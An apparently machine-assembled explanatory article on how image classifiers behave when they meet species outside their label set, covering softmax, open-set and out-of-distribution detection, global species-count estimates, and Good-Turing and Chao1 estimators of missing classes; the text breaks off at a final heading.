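# How classifiers behave on categories that no one has yet catalogued

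## What is an uncatalogued category, and what does a classifier do when it meets one?

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and outputs one class from a fixed list, called its label set. Ecologists use classifiers to name the animals in photographs from unattended cameras, and others sort scanned documents, road scenes and medical images. The world contains more classes than any label set does. Some of the missing classes have names and entries in other databases, but others, including most insect species, have no name because no one has described them.

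In *Insect Identification in the Wild*, Jain, Cunha and colleagues (2024) built a moth classifier for Central America. They worked with regional specialists to list the moths that could occur there, then looked for photographs of each species in the Global Biodiversity Information Facility (GBIF), a public database of records from museums, research institutions and amateur naturalists. They dropped any species with fewer than five images, which left 636 species and about 99,000 photographs. Their best classifier named the right species in nearly 89% of the photographs set aside for testing.

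In January 2023, a research group spent four nights on Barro Colorado Island in Panama testing an automatic trap that draws moths to a white surface with ultraviolet light and photographs them. In Espace pour la vie's blog post *Nocturnal insects under the Insectarium’s watchful eye*, a member of the expedition estimates that the group identified more than 500 moth species in the photographs, about 125 of them new. Chen, Lang and colleagues (2025) used 197 photographs from the same island in *Open-Insect*, a benchmark for detecting unknown species. These show 133 species outside the classifier's list of 636. The team considers 59 of the 133 probably undescribed (a table caption gives 57) because their DNA differs by more than 1.5% from the closest match in a reference library. When the classifier is given a photograph of one of those 59, it returns one of its 636 names, any of which would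 be wrong.

### From photograph to label

A modern image classifier is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, divide it into two parts. A feature extractor turns the pixels into a shorter list of numbers, the features, which capture patterns that help distinguish the training classes. A classification layer then combines the features into one raw score per class, called a logit, so a classifier with 636 species produces 636 logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative.

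The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. If zₖ is the logit of class k and there are K classes, then

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), where j runs from 1 to K.

The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the K probabilities add up to one. The classifier outputs the class with the largest probability as its label. Suppose the label set contains three moths, with logits of 4, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 64.7, so the probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, and the classifier outputs the first moth.

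The closed-world assumption is that every input belongs to some class in the label set. It enters this formula through the denominator, which sums over the K known classes and has no term for anything else, so those classes divide the whole probability among themselves. In effect, softmax gives the probability of each species on the condition that the photograph shows one of the 636. Even if a photograph produced 636 equal logits, giving each species a probability of 1/636, or about 0.16%, the last step would still pick one.

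Training builds in the same assumption. Each training photograph has one of the 636 labels, and training adjusts the network to raise that label's probability and lower the combined probability of the other 635. In *Towards Open World Recognition*, Bendale and Boult (2014) say that closed-world recognition dominated partly because researchers had formalised the field's tools as ways of selecting the most likely class from a closed set.

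A classifier sometimes gives a strange moth low, evenly spread probabilities, as one would hope, but nothing in ordinary training enforces this. Li and colleagues point out that a cat-versus-dog network may confidently label an airplane as one or the other if the airplane happens to contain features that distinguish cats from dogs.

### Why a class is missing

An unknown class is any class outside the label set. Chen and colleagues list several reasons why a species might be missing from the label set, and how to fix the omission depends on the reason.

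Sometimes photographs of a species exist, but developers did not use them because the species was not on their checklist. Jain and colleagues' camera traps photographed 16 moth species that were missing from their regional checklists. For Central America, Chen and colleagues found photographs of 1,724 moth species that had been recorded in or just around the region but were not in the label set, more than two and a half times as many as the label set contained. Retraining on a longer list would fix these omissions.

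Other species have a formal description and a name but no training examples. The Catalogue of Life, a global checklist, lists over two million species, and by the same team's count only 65% of them have any record in GBIF. That leaves roughly 700,000 without one, and a record may not include a photograph. Some models can still name a class that was absent from their training data from its scientific name, a reference image or a DNA barcode.

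An undescribed species has no name, and no expert could supply the correct label for it. A photograph of it may well exist, perhaps even in a training set, either unlabelled or labelled as a look-alike species. Collecting more data does not help by itself, because a taxonomist first has to decide that the class exists.

The network cannot distinguish these situations because its final layer has no output for the moth in any of them, whether a field guide lists the moth's name or no one has named it.

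### Three research problems with similar names

Open-set recognition means classifying inputs from known classes correctly while rejecting inputs from unknown ones. In *Known Meets Unknown*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025) treat it as a problem with K + 1 labels, one for each known class and one for everything else. The Central American classifier would then have 637 possible outputs, and undescribed moths would get the same label as beetles.

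In open-world recognition, as Bendale and Boult define it, the system marks an input as unknown, a labelling process sorts the unknown inputs into new classes, and an incremental learning step adds those classes to the classifier. If the labelling finds m new classes, the number of known classes grows from K to K + m. Bendale and Boult assume that people do the labelling. A person can label a new type of office chair in seconds, but labelling an uncatalogued moth from Barro Colorado Island requires taxonomic research.

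Out-of-distribution detection means detecting inputs that differ from the training data in any way, and belonging to a new class is only one way to differ. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, use the example of a vehicle whose vision system has learned to recognise cars by day. Researchers call a bicycle a semantic shift because it is a new class, and a car at night a covariate shift because it is a known class in unfamiliar conditions. The team also tested covariate shift with Waterbirds, a dataset of photographs of known bird species pasted onto unrelated backgrounds.

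Moth researchers constantly encounter covariate shift because camera traps take worse pictures than people do. Jain and colleagues trained classifiers on photographs taken by people and then tested them on trap images, which were often small, blurred or badly lit. For the same set of species in northeastern North America, the accuracy of one of their strongest classifiers fell from about 92% to 77%. Every moth in that comparison belonged to a species in the label set, so a detector that flagged anything unusual could give a biologist looking for new species many blurred pictures of common ones.

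Researchers do not follow these definitions strictly. Most recent work called out-of-distribution detection focuses on new classes, as Chen and colleagues observe, so its methods carry over to open-set recognition. Some test sets now try to isolate the new-class problem. For example, *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) introduced one that minimizes covariate shift.

### Scoring a rejection

Systems that reject inputs usually do so based on confidence, here meaning the largest softmax probability, which was 0.844 in the example with three moths. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) used confidence to detect both kinds of example named in its title. A developer chooses a threshold, and the classifier abstains when its confidence is lower. At a threshold of 0.9, it would not label the moth it classified with a confidence of 0.844.

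A classifier can also abstain partially, by naming a higher taxonomic rank instead of a species. Jain and colleagues calculate the probability of a genus, the rank above species, by adding up the probabilities of its species. If three species in one genus have 0.40, 0.35 and 0.20, no species reaches 0.9, but the genus does, with 0.95. The team's human annotators likewise named the species of only 5,374 of the 14,105 moths in the trap images and stopped at a higher rank for the rest.

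A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. When it labels 1,000 photographs with a confidence of 0.9, about 900 of the labels should be right. If only 800 are right, the classifier is overconfident by ten percentage points. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that the networks of its day were more accurate than earlier ones but worse calibrated. It also found that the most effective correction was often a very simple one, temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same constant before the softmax step. Dividing logits of 4, 2 and 1 by two lowers the confidence from 0.844 to about 0.63 and leaves the label unchanged. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that current-generation networks are typically underconfident, rather than overconfident, on familiar data.

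None of this shows what happens with unknown classes, because the usual measurements use inputs that have a correct answer in the label set. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 photographs show unlisted species. The classifier gets all 200 wrong. If it stays perfectly calibrated on the other 800, it gets 720 right, so its overall accuracy is 72%, not the stated 90%. Published accuracy figures can hide this drop. Jain and colleagues tested a classifier on trap images from northeastern North America and western Europe, and it was more than 90% accurate when it abstained below a confidence of 0.5. But they had removed the 16 species outside their checklists before evaluating it, so the figure covers only known classes.

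A system that can abstain may also wrongly reject inputs from classes it knows. The share of known-class inputs it rejects this way is its false alarm rate. In their test on the Panamanian moths, Chen and colleagues cap this rate at 5% and then measure what share of the unlisted species' photographs the system catches. When unlisted species are rare, even a 5% rate can mean that most flagged photographs are false alarms. For example, if 100 of 10,000 photographs show unlisted species, a detector might catch 60 of them but also flag 495 of the other 9,900. A taxonomist who checks all 555 flagged photographs would find an unlisted species in about one in nine.

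AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score separates known from unknown inputs without choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a random input from an unknown class gets a higher novelty score than a random input from a known class, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. Suppose the novelty score is one minus the confidence, three listed moths score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and two unlisted moths score 0.5 and 0.8. The unlisted moth scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a listed and an unlisted moth, so the AUROC is 83%. The curve plots the share of unknowns caught against the false alarm rate as the threshold changes. Because the area covers every threshold, including those that produce too many false alarms for any field project, a respectable AUROC can accompany poor detection at a false alarm rate of 5%.

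### What a held-out class can imitate

Computing any of these numbers requires photographs that certainly show unknown classes, and few such photographs of undescribed species are available. Experimenters therefore withhold a known class from training and treat it as unknown. This is called a held-out class. Chen and colleagues say they use described species to simulate new ones because they have so little data on actual new species.

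An experiment that withholds a class from training exactly reproduces the case where photographs of the class exist but the developers left it off the list. It comes close for a described species without training examples, although experimenters can only withhold species that somebody has photographed. For an undescribed species, it reproduces only the absence from training, and experimenters can fail to ensure even that.

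*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a detector that was supposed to flag scanned memos as an unknown type of document. Its AUROC was 32.6%, far worse than guessing. Balachandran traced the low score to the presence of memos in the underlying model's training data and among the examples from which the detector had learned what a familiar document looks like. The detector correctly scored memos as familiar, but the benchmark counted this as an error. When Balachandran deleted the memos and retrained, the AUROC rose to 91.1%.

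Pretrained networks raise a milder version of the same worry, since their pretraining may have included the withheld class. *Cross-domain Open-world Discovery* (2024) tested this by training one feature extractor on all of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and another on ImageNet without the withheld classes. Performance differed only marginally. This is partly reassuring, but the test covered one dataset of office objects and one type of network. Exposure was also lighter than in Balachandran's case, where the memos were part of the data that defined "familiar".

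Even a perfectly withheld class differs from an undescribed species, because people have described the species they could find and tell apart. Those still undescribed are probably disproportionately rare moths and moths that closely resemble described ones, and the close resemblances are the hard case for a classifier. Chen and colleagues try to narrow this gap by withholding moths with records in or just outside each region, reasoning that many of these also live in the region itself, where nobody has yet observed them. The photographs from Barro Colorado Island serve as a check on that choice, but even there the species' novelty is inferred from DNA, and none of the 59 species had yet been formally described.

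## How many species have not been described?

Taxonomists have named between 2 and 2.5 million species. Even that number is uncertain, because collections sometimes use different names, or synonyms, for the same species. *Ecological science and tomorrow's world* (2010) cites a synonym rate of around 20% in most invertebrate collections. The Catalogue of Life also lists many synonyms, and *Evaluating the use of taxonomy in the IUCN Red List* (2026) describes the catalogue as still incomplete.

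The number of species that exist is far less certain. Published estimates range from 2 million to 3 trillion (Wiens, 2023, *How many species are there on Earth?*). Taxonomists have already described more species than the lowest estimate. The others differ mainly in how they treat insects and microbes, and in what they count as a species.

### Extrapolating from genera, families and phyla

The most widely used estimate of the total number of species, about 8.7 million, comes from Mora, Tittensor and colleagues (2011), in *How Many Species Are There on Earth and in the Ocean?* Biologists group species into genera, genera into families, and so on through orders and classes up to phyla. They find new species constantly but hardly ever find a new phylum. Because the higher ranks are nearly complete, Mora and colleagues could use the number of groups at those ranks to predict the number of species.

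"How Many Species Are There on Earth and in the Ocean?" (Mora et al., 2011) estimates the number of species from the number of groups at higher ranks. For each rank from phylum to genus, it plots how many groups biologists had described over time and fits curves that level off, to estimate the final count. It then plots these five final counts against rank, with phylum as 1 and genus as 5, and extends the fitted curve to species, at 6. The method's predictions agreed with the species totals of 18 groups for which those totals are relatively well known, though most of the totals were themselves approximations by experts.

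| Group | Species catalogued in 2011 | Predicted total |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 953,000 | 7,770,000 |
| Fungi | 43,000 | 611,000 |
| Plants | 216,000 | 298,000 |
| Protozoa and chromists (including diatoms) | 21,000 | 63,900 |
| Bacteria and archaea | 10,900 | 10,100 |

The predictions sum to 8.74 million species, excluding bacteria and archaea, with a standard error of 1.3 million. The catalogue held 1.23 million of these, so about 86% remained undescribed. In the ocean alone, 91% were undescribed. The 86% covers the whole planet, though some later work, including that of Chen and colleagues, quotes it as a figure for land. Subtracting the marine species leaves about 84% undescribed on land and in fresh water.

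Two rows of the table show the method's limits. The method predicts fewer bacteria and archaea than biologists had already catalogued. Mora and colleagues present that number only as a lower bound, because biologists were still finding new bacterial groups at every rank and the curves had not begun to flatten. The plant row is more worrying, since plants are well studied and the standard error was only 8,200. The Global Plant Council estimates that about 350,000 vascular plants (a group that excludes mosses) are already known and as many as 100,000 more are still to be named. The known plants already exceed the predicted total by about 50,000. An incomplete database probably lowered the prediction, since Mora and colleagues' own tests showed that their curves are too low when the inventory is very incomplete. Botanists have since improved the inventory. RBG Kew's *State of the World's Plants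 and Fungi* (2023) drew on a new checklist of all known vascular plants and their distributions, which had taken more than 35 years to compile.

Another doubt is that the higher ranks are themselves incomplete. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *Knowledge of biodiversity is advancing faster than species loss* (2026), Wiens and colleagues found that biologists described more than 700 new genera, 20 families and 3 orders a year between 2015 and 2020. José Prenda, a zoologist commenting there, argues that this rate should raise estimates of all life to tens or even hundreds of millions of species. That seems too strong for insects, which have about 130,000 genera. Even if all the new genera were insects, the total would grow by about half a percent a year at most, and Mora and colleagues' curves already allow for undiscovered genera. The objection is stronger for microscopic marine organisms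 and parasites, which are the main source of the new families and orders.

### From Costa Rican wasps to the world's insects

For decades, most estimates put the number of insect species at around six million. In June 2026, Colwell, Guzman and colleagues raised this to between 14 and 20 million in *Constructing a lower-bound estimate of the global number of insect species*. They scaled up from one conservation area in northwestern Costa Rica, the Área de Conservación Guanacaste.

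The team first collected insects with 15 Malaise traps, tent-shaped nets that funnel flying insects into a container of preservative. The traps stood along a 100-kilometre line from dry forest through cloud forest to rainforest, and their running times added up to 69 years. The team obtained DNA barcodes, which are short standard stretches of DNA, from 1,633,855 of the insects. It grouped the barcodes into 53,945 clusters and counted each cluster as a species.

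To estimate how many species the traps had missed, the team examined one heavily studied subfamily, the Microgastrinae, wasps whose larvae develop inside caterpillars. The 15 traps had caught 388 species, and another 15 traps elsewhere in the area had caught 576. Local field workers had found 889 species by collecting caterpillars for more than 40 years and raising them to see what emerged. Together, the three sources contained 1,414 species, about three quarters of which appeared in only one source. Because the sources overlapped so little, many other species were probably missing from all three. Based on the overlap, a statistical estimator that epidemiologists have used to count unreported hepatitis cases gave a lower bound of 2,394 species, with a 95% confidence interval of 2,221 to 2,604.

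The original traps had therefore caught 388 of at least 2,394 microgastrine species, or about 16%. Colwell and colleagues assumed that they had caught the same share of all insects:

53,945 × 2,394 / 388 ≈ 333,000 insect species in the conservation area.

The team used trees to scale its local estimate of 333,000 up to the whole planet. A Costa Rican botanist on the team estimated that the area has 1,200 to 1,500 tree species, and a published statistical estimate for the Earth is 73,274. Dividing 73,274 by 1,200 gives a factor of about 61, and multiplying that by 333,000 gives about 20.3 million. Using 1,500 local tree species instead gives 16.3 million. The team repeated the calculation with mammals, amphibians and giant silk moths in place of trees. The four headline estimates range from 14.2 to 20.3 million and average 17.3 million.

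Most of the increase over the old figure comes from species that nobody has caught. Across all projects in the area, researchers had barcoded more than 93,000 species by December 2024, nearly all of them insects. Multiplying that number by 61 gives 5.7 million, close to the old consensus. Reaching 20 million requires replacing the 93,000 observed species with an estimated 333,000, which assumes that microgastrine wasps escape traps about as often as other insects do. Colwell and colleagues found that 9.3% of microgastrine species appeared both in the traps and among the reared wasps, close to the average of 9.5% for 12 related subfamilies. But all of these subfamilies belong to the same superfamily of parasitic wasps, so the comparison is weak evidence about flies or beetles. If the traps had caught 30% of all insect species, the global estimate would fall to about 11 million.

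Other errors probably make the estimate too low. The traps stood on the ground, and Colwell and colleagues cite work from the Amazon in which ground-level traps missed 38% of fly species. Malaise traps also catch beetles poorly. The tree ratio seems to apply outside the tropics too. Canada has an estimated 402 insect species for each tree species and California has 271, compared with 277 in the Costa Rican area under the 20.3 million estimate.

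The estimate also depends on the choice of comparison groups. The team considered birds, dragonflies, hawkmoths and butterflies, but dropped them because their species have large geographical ranges. Such groups tend to have smaller scaling factors, so dropping them tends to raise the average. The decision is plausibly justified, because most tropical insects probably have small ranges, and the mix of microgastrine species changed markedly between traps a short distance apart. Still, the team says it cannot measure typical range size for these insects directly, and calls its cut-off of 300,000 square kilometres arbitrary.

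In a letter to the journal, Fattorini and Borges objected that uncertainty builds up over several such steps. In *Reply to Fattorini and Borges* (2026), Colwell and colleagues concede that their confidence intervals take the tree and animal counts as given, but maintain that the second step, scaling from wasps to all insects, adds no uncertainty because it only divides by a fixed count of wasp species. The count is fixed, but the assumption that all insects resemble the wasps is uncertain, and no interval accounts for that. The range of 14 to 20 million is best read as a set of scenarios. The study gives good evidence for well over six million insect species, but weaker evidence for 20 million rather than 12 million. Nigel Stork, who helped produce the earlier, lower estimates, nevertheless called the work "a game changer" in Scientific American's *Earth is home to 20 million insect species*.

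### Species that look the same

Li and Wiens had already used another method to estimate that there are 21 million insect species. They included cryptic species, which differ genetically but are hard for taxonomists to tell apart by eye. In studies that examined DNA, each insect species recognised by appearance contained about three cryptic ones on average. Li and Wiens applied this ratio to roughly six million visibly distinct species.

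Wiens gives two reasons why this estimate might be too high. Large barcoding surveys have found fewer cryptic species than studies of single species, perhaps because researchers choose to study species they already suspect of containing several. Undescribed insects may also have smaller ranges than described ones, which would make them less likely to contain cryptic species. The agreement with Colwell and colleagues is encouraging, but each figure depends on a large multiplier that nobody has tested across insects as a whole.

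Cryptic species, which look like a familiar species, matter a great deal for image classifiers. If Li and Wiens are right, about 14 million insect species are cryptic. A classifier that sees one may name its look-alike with high confidence, and the photograph may contain nothing that would justify rejecting that name. DNA clusters are also imperfect. In the tests that Colwell and colleagues cite, clusters matched species defined by appearance 89% of the time, merged several species in about 8% of cases and split one species in about 3%.

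### Why microbial estimates differ a millionfold

Estimates differ much more for bacteria and archaea. *A census-based estimate of Earth's bacterial and archaeal diversity* (Louca, Mazel and colleagues, 2019) puts the number of species in the low millions, while *More support for Earth's massive microbiome* (Lennon and Locey, 2020) puts the number of microbial species at a trillion or more.

The estimate of a trillion species comes partly from a scaling law, a formula that relates the number of species S in a community to the number of individuals N. A common form is S = cNᶻ, where c and z are constants. Researchers fit the law to communities they can sample, then set N to the number of microbes on Earth. Extrapolating this far magnifies small errors. If the largest sampled community has 10⁸ cells and the planet has 10³⁰, the law must hold over another 22 powers of ten, and changing z from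 0.35 to 0.40 over that range multiplies the estimate by about 13.

Louca and colleagues argued that a scaling law fitted to individual communities cannot be extended to the whole planet. They instead fitted a distribution of species abundances to thousands of samples from hundreds of environments. Lennon and Locey replied that this analysis violated sampling theory, and that the same data, reanalysed, support the estimate of a trillion species. In *Macroevolutionary constraints on global microbial diversity*, Fishman and Lennon (2023) later simulated four billion years of species forming and dying out at constant rates, and found that more than a trillion species could exist today. This removes one possible objection to the high estimate, but is only weak evidence that a trillion species exist.

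The count also depends on how a species is defined. Microbiologists usually count clusters of similar DNA sequences, and a stricter similarity cut-off yields more species from the same sequences. Bacteria also swap genes across lineages, which makes species harder to separate. As Mora and colleagues point out, biologists allow much more genetic variation within a bacterial species than within most plant or animal species, so the sum of the two counts has no clear meaning.

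Much of the recent evidence on fungi comes from DNA in soil, which RBG Kew combined with physical specimens for its 2023 report. In one analysis that Wiens describes, researchers found 1.1 million putative fungal species and projected a total of 6.3 million, ten times Mora and colleagues' figure. They had first excluded 9.5 million potential species that each appeared as a single sequence, nearly nine times as many as they kept. A sequence seen only once may come from a very rare fungus or from a laboratory error.

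The largest estimates of the number of animal species come from counting the species that live in or on other animals. Wiens cites a review suggesting that each insect species might host its own mite, nematode worm and single-celled parasites, which could bring the total for all life above 100 million species. He notes that this suggestion rests on relatively few case studies.

### How quickly taxonomists are describing them

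In December 2025, Wiens and colleagues published an analysis of the taxonomic histories of about two million species in *Science Advances*. The University of Arizona's *New species are now being discovered faster than ever before, study suggests* reports that taxonomists described more than 16,000 species a year between 2015 and 2020. These included over 10,000 animals, of which roughly 6,000 were insects, along with 2,500 plants and 2,000 fungi. *Croaking for haste* (2026) cites an overall rate of 20,000 a year.

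The team also projected that taxonomists will eventually describe as many as 115,000 fish species, up from 42,000 so far, and 41,000 amphibian species, up from 9,000. If these projections are right, nearly two thirds of fish species and more than three quarters of amphibian species have not been described, even though biologists have studied both groups for centuries.

These projections should be treated with caution because they extend the past rate of description into the future. Mora and colleagues avoided doing this for species, arguing that it works only once the curve of species described over time has begun to level off. Even in Europe, which has had the densest concentration of taxonomists for 250 years, *New Species in the Old World* (2012) found that the rate of description was still rising, and concluded that the data were not enough even to estimate the final total. More taxonomists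 or better tools can also steepen a curve. *Taxonomic description curves of major lineages* (2025) found that social as well as biological factors shape the curves of the 47 groups it examined.

A few inventories are nearly complete. Colwell and colleagues note that fewer than ten new bird species are described each year. *Taxonomic efforts in deep sea hydrothermal vents are approaching total coverage* (2026) reports that the list of species found only at such vents, 585 in its analysis, is levelling off. The closed-world assumption is nearly true for a bird classifier with a full regional checklist, but it fails for a tropical moth classifier however carefully the developers assemble the list.

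Most insect species will remain undescribed for a very long time. Counts of described insects range from about 1.1 million, according to the University of Arizona, to 1.5 million, according to Scientific American. If there are 14 million species in total, roughly 13 million are still undescribed. Taxonomists describe about 10,000 new animals a year, and if all of them were insects, the work would take 1,300 years. At the actual rate of 6,000 insects a year, it would take almost 2,200. Even if the total were six million, an older estimate, it would take about 800 years. Describing all 13 million in a century would require 130,000 descriptions a year, more than 20 times the present rate.

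A species can also remain undescribed for years after somebody first collects it. *Croaking for haste* found that, for frogs from four highly diverse tropical regions, an average of 11.3 years passed between the collection of the first type specimen (a specimen on which the description formally rests) and publication. Collecting the specimens took 4.5 of those years, and describing the species took 6.8. A photograph of such a frog could therefore be in a database for a decade before anyone could give it a correct species label.

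### Named species without photographs

A classifier can't necessarily identify a species just because it has been formally described. In Chen and colleagues' January 2025 count, about a third of catalogued species had no record in GBIF. If the same share holds for insects, and there are 14 to 20 million insect species in total, only about 4% to 7% of them have both a name and a GBIF record.

Even fewer species have usable photographs. Jain and colleagues' moth dataset covers 5,364 species across three regions, and Chen and colleagues supplemented it with GBIF images of another 28,388, for a total of just under 34,000. *Taxonomic description curves of major lineages* reports about 148,000 described species of moths and butterflies. The comparison is rough because the image collection was not meant to cover every species and the larger number includes butterflies.

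More photography would fill part of this gap, but many named species are hard to find again. According to *Ecological science and tomorrow's world*, scientists know roughly 40% of beetle species from only one site, and some from a single specimen. Such a beetle could not easily meet even the five-image minimum that Jain and colleagues set for their moths. Mora and colleagues say that existing catalogues favour conspicuous, abundant species with large bodies and wide ranges. The species still missing are therefore likely to be small and local, and hard to photograph even after they are named.

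Some insects have also been photographed without being given a species name. In the Costa Rican project, laboratory staff photographed each barcoded insect and linked the image to its DNA record, which produced well over a million pictures. They identified the insects to order, family and subfamily, but for many the only species-level label is a DNA cluster number.

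## How can a sample show how much it has missed?

The share of moths in a trap that belong to species outside a classifier's label set depends on both how many species are missing and how common they are. Ten thousand undescribed species cause few errors if together they make up only one moth in a million, but a single common species that the developers overlooked could cause most of the errors.

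In statistics, the missing mass is the probability that the next observation belongs to a class not yet observed. A sample contains good evidence about it in the classes that were observed only once or twice. Suppose a trap catches 1,000 moths of 300 species, with 60 species caught once and 20 caught twice. Those figures are enough to estimate the missing mass and to put a minimum on the number of species the trap missed.

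### The Good-Turing estimate

Alan Turing devised the method while breaking German naval codes in the Second World War. According to McAllester and Schapire's *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, Enigma operators chose three-letter sequences from a book and tended to pick the same ones repeatedly, such as the entry at the top of a page where the binding had creased. Turing wanted to know how likely it was that the current sequence had already been used. His colleague I. J. Good published the method in 1953. It estimates the missing mass as the share of observations whose class appeared exactly once, or f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of classes seen once and n is the sample size. For the 1,000 moths, the estimate is 60/1,000, or 6%.

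We can see why this works by leaving out each moth in turn and checking whether its species occurs among the other 999. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) uses this leave-one-out argument to construct the estimate. The species occurs again for all but the 60 singletons. If the order of capture does not matter, each moth was equally likely to have been caught last, so the last moth would have been new about 6% of the time. The next moth should be new about as often.

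Let p be the probability that a given moth belongs to a particular species. The probability that none of the n moths belongs to that species is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the expected missing mass is the sum of p(1 − p)ⁿ over all species. The species appears exactly once with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, so the expected value of f₁/n is the sum of p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ over all species. The two sums differ only by a factor of 1 − p in each term, which is close to one for any rare species. McAllester and Schapire show that the estimate is too high on average, but by no more than 1/n, which is a tenth of a percentage point for 1,000 moths.

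### How far off the estimate can be

A small average error does not rule out a large error in one particular sample. McAllester and Schapire proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

missing mass ≤ f₁/n + (2√2 + √3) × √(ln(3/δ)/n).

The bound holds however the moths are distributed among species, but this generality makes its margin wide. At a confidence level of 95%, it puts the missing mass for the 1,000 moths below about 35%. McAllester and Ortiz (2003) obtained better constants in *Concentration Inequalities for the Missing Mass and for Histogram Rule Error*. Combining their inequalities as in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which uses Good-Turing to explain errors by language models, reduces the 35% to about 21%.

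Typical errors are much smaller than these ceilings. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) found that the mean squared error of Good-Turing is between 0.608/n and 0.617/n for the distribution on which it performs worst. With 1,000 moths, that corresponds to an error of about 2.5 percentage points.

Chang, Grabchak and Zhang (2025), in *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator*, compared the intervals that statisticians have proposed. The standard one for large samples is

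f₁/n ± 1.96 × √(f₁ + 2f₂)/n,

where f₂ is the number of species seen twice. For the moths, the square root is exactly 10, so the interval is 6% plus or minus 2 points. This formula breaks down for a nearly complete inventory. If no species appeared only once or twice, the interval would shrink to the single value zero, as though nothing could be missing. Chang and colleagues therefore switch to an interval based on the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events, when the square root is below 2. With no singletons among 1,000 moths, that interval runs from zero to about 0.37%. In their simulations with equally common species, the combined rule contained the true value at least as often as either interval did alone.

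*Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) cites a proof that no estimator of the missing mass has a reliably small relative error for every possible distribution. An error of 0.1 percentage points is trivial when the missing mass is 6%, but when it is 0.01%, the same error makes the estimate wrong by a factor of about ten, which matters if the unlisted class is dangerous.

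Newer methods improve on Good-Turing for a related task, estimating the probability of every class at once. In *Besting Good–Turing*, Han, Niles-Weed and colleagues (2025) infer the overall mix of common and rare classes from the counts, then use it to adjust each class's estimate. They prove that their method is close to the best possible and that Good-Turing is not, and their method also performed best in their tests on English text and US surnames. But their analysis assumes a known list of possible classes, some of which are absent from the sample. A tropical moth survey has no such list, so their result is not a reason to stop using f₁/n to estimate the missing mass.

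### From missing mass to missing species

Leaving out one moth also gives the probability of the species seen exactly once. Twenty species appeared twice, which accounts for 40 moths. Removing any one of those 40 leaves a species with a single remaining moth, so the chance that the next moth belongs to a once-seen species is about 40/1,000, or 4%. There are 60 such species, so each has an average probability of about 0.067%. (Their share of the sample, 0.1% each, is too high, because a rare species that appears at all has been lucky.)

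If the unseen species were as common as the once-seen ones, 90 of them would account for the 6% missing mass, since 6% divided by 0.067% is 90. Unseen species are usually rarer than that, so it takes more of them to make up 6%. Ninety is therefore a minimum. This reasoning leads to the Chao1 estimator, named after the statistician Anne Chao:

estimated species = observed species + f₁²/(2f₂).

Here it gives 300 + 3,600/40 = 390 species. The sample is therefore missing at least 90 species, or 23% of the estimated total, even though its missing mass is only 6%.

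*Convergence of Chao Unseen Species Estimator* (2020) gives the formal proof, which applies the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality to the expected counts. If f₀, f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of species seen zero times, once and twice, then E[f₀] × E[f₂] ≥ E[f₁]²/2, and dividing by E[f₂] gives the bound. Equality holds only when all species are equally common. Because the inequality concerns expected values, Chao1 can still exceed the true number in an unlucky sample.

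A sample cannot also set a maximum on the number of species it has missed. If a million more species were added to the forest, and together they made up one moth in a million, a catch of 1,000 moths would contain none of them about 99.9% of the time. It would then look the same as a catch from the original forest.

An insect survey shows the same gap between the missing mass and the number of missing species. *Spatiotemporal diversity, structure and trophic guilds of insect assemblages* reports 434 insects of 75 species from Sabkha Djendli, a semi-arid salt flat. About 33 species appeared only once, so the missing mass was roughly 7.6%. The Chao1 estimate of the total was 128 species, with a 95% interval from 96 to 204, so around 40% of the species were missing from the sample.

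Other simple estimators disagree with Chao1 on the same data. Schmitz and Rahmann (2025) describe several in *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation*. One divides the number of observed species by one minus the missing mass, which gives 319 species for the 1,000 moths. Two versions of another method, the jackknife, give 360 and 400. In Schmitz and Rahmann's tests, the simple estimators tended to underestimate richness when species differed greatly in abundance and the sample was only 1% to 5% of the population. Tropical insect surveys usually meet both conditions, and most of their samples are far below 1%.

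All of these estimates depend heavily on the singletons, some of which may be laboratory errors. *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* (Chiu and Chao, 2016) notes that such errors can push singletons above 60% of the taxa in a sample. Suppose 30 of the 60 once-seen moths were misidentified members of common species. Correcting this would halve the estimated missing mass, to 3%, but would cut the estimated minimum number of unseen species by three quarters, from 90 to about 22, because Chao1 squares f₁. Discarding every singleton would not solve the problem, because the estimated missing mass would then be zero. Chiu and Chao instead estimate the true number of singletons from the numbers of species seen two, three and four times.

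Cryptic species cause the opposite error. A person sorting by eye counts a rare moth as its common look-alike, so the sample shows one fewer singleton (a species seen only once). Estimates based on appearance therefore cover only the species that people can tell apart.

### What this means for a classifier

Suppose developers train a classifier on the 300 species in the sample and leave it at the same trap. They should expect about 60 of the next 1,000 moths to belong to species outside the label set, whether the forest holds 90 unseen species or 9,000. The missing mass affects how often this classifier will be wrong. Whether the world has 6 million or 20 million insect species is disputed and important for taxonomy, but it barely affects the classifier's error rate.

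Developers often drop species with too few pictures from the label set, which can raise that figure. Requiring two photographs per species would remove the 60 species seen only once, whose combined probability is about 4%, and raise the classifier's exposure from 6% to 10%. The five-image minimum that Jain and colleagues used for their moths would raise it further.

The number of missing species matters more when the aim is to find them. A biologist hoping to collect all 90 would need a much larger catch, because the chance that the next specimen belongs to a particular missing species is, on average, at most about one in 1,500.

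### How far ahead a sample can predict

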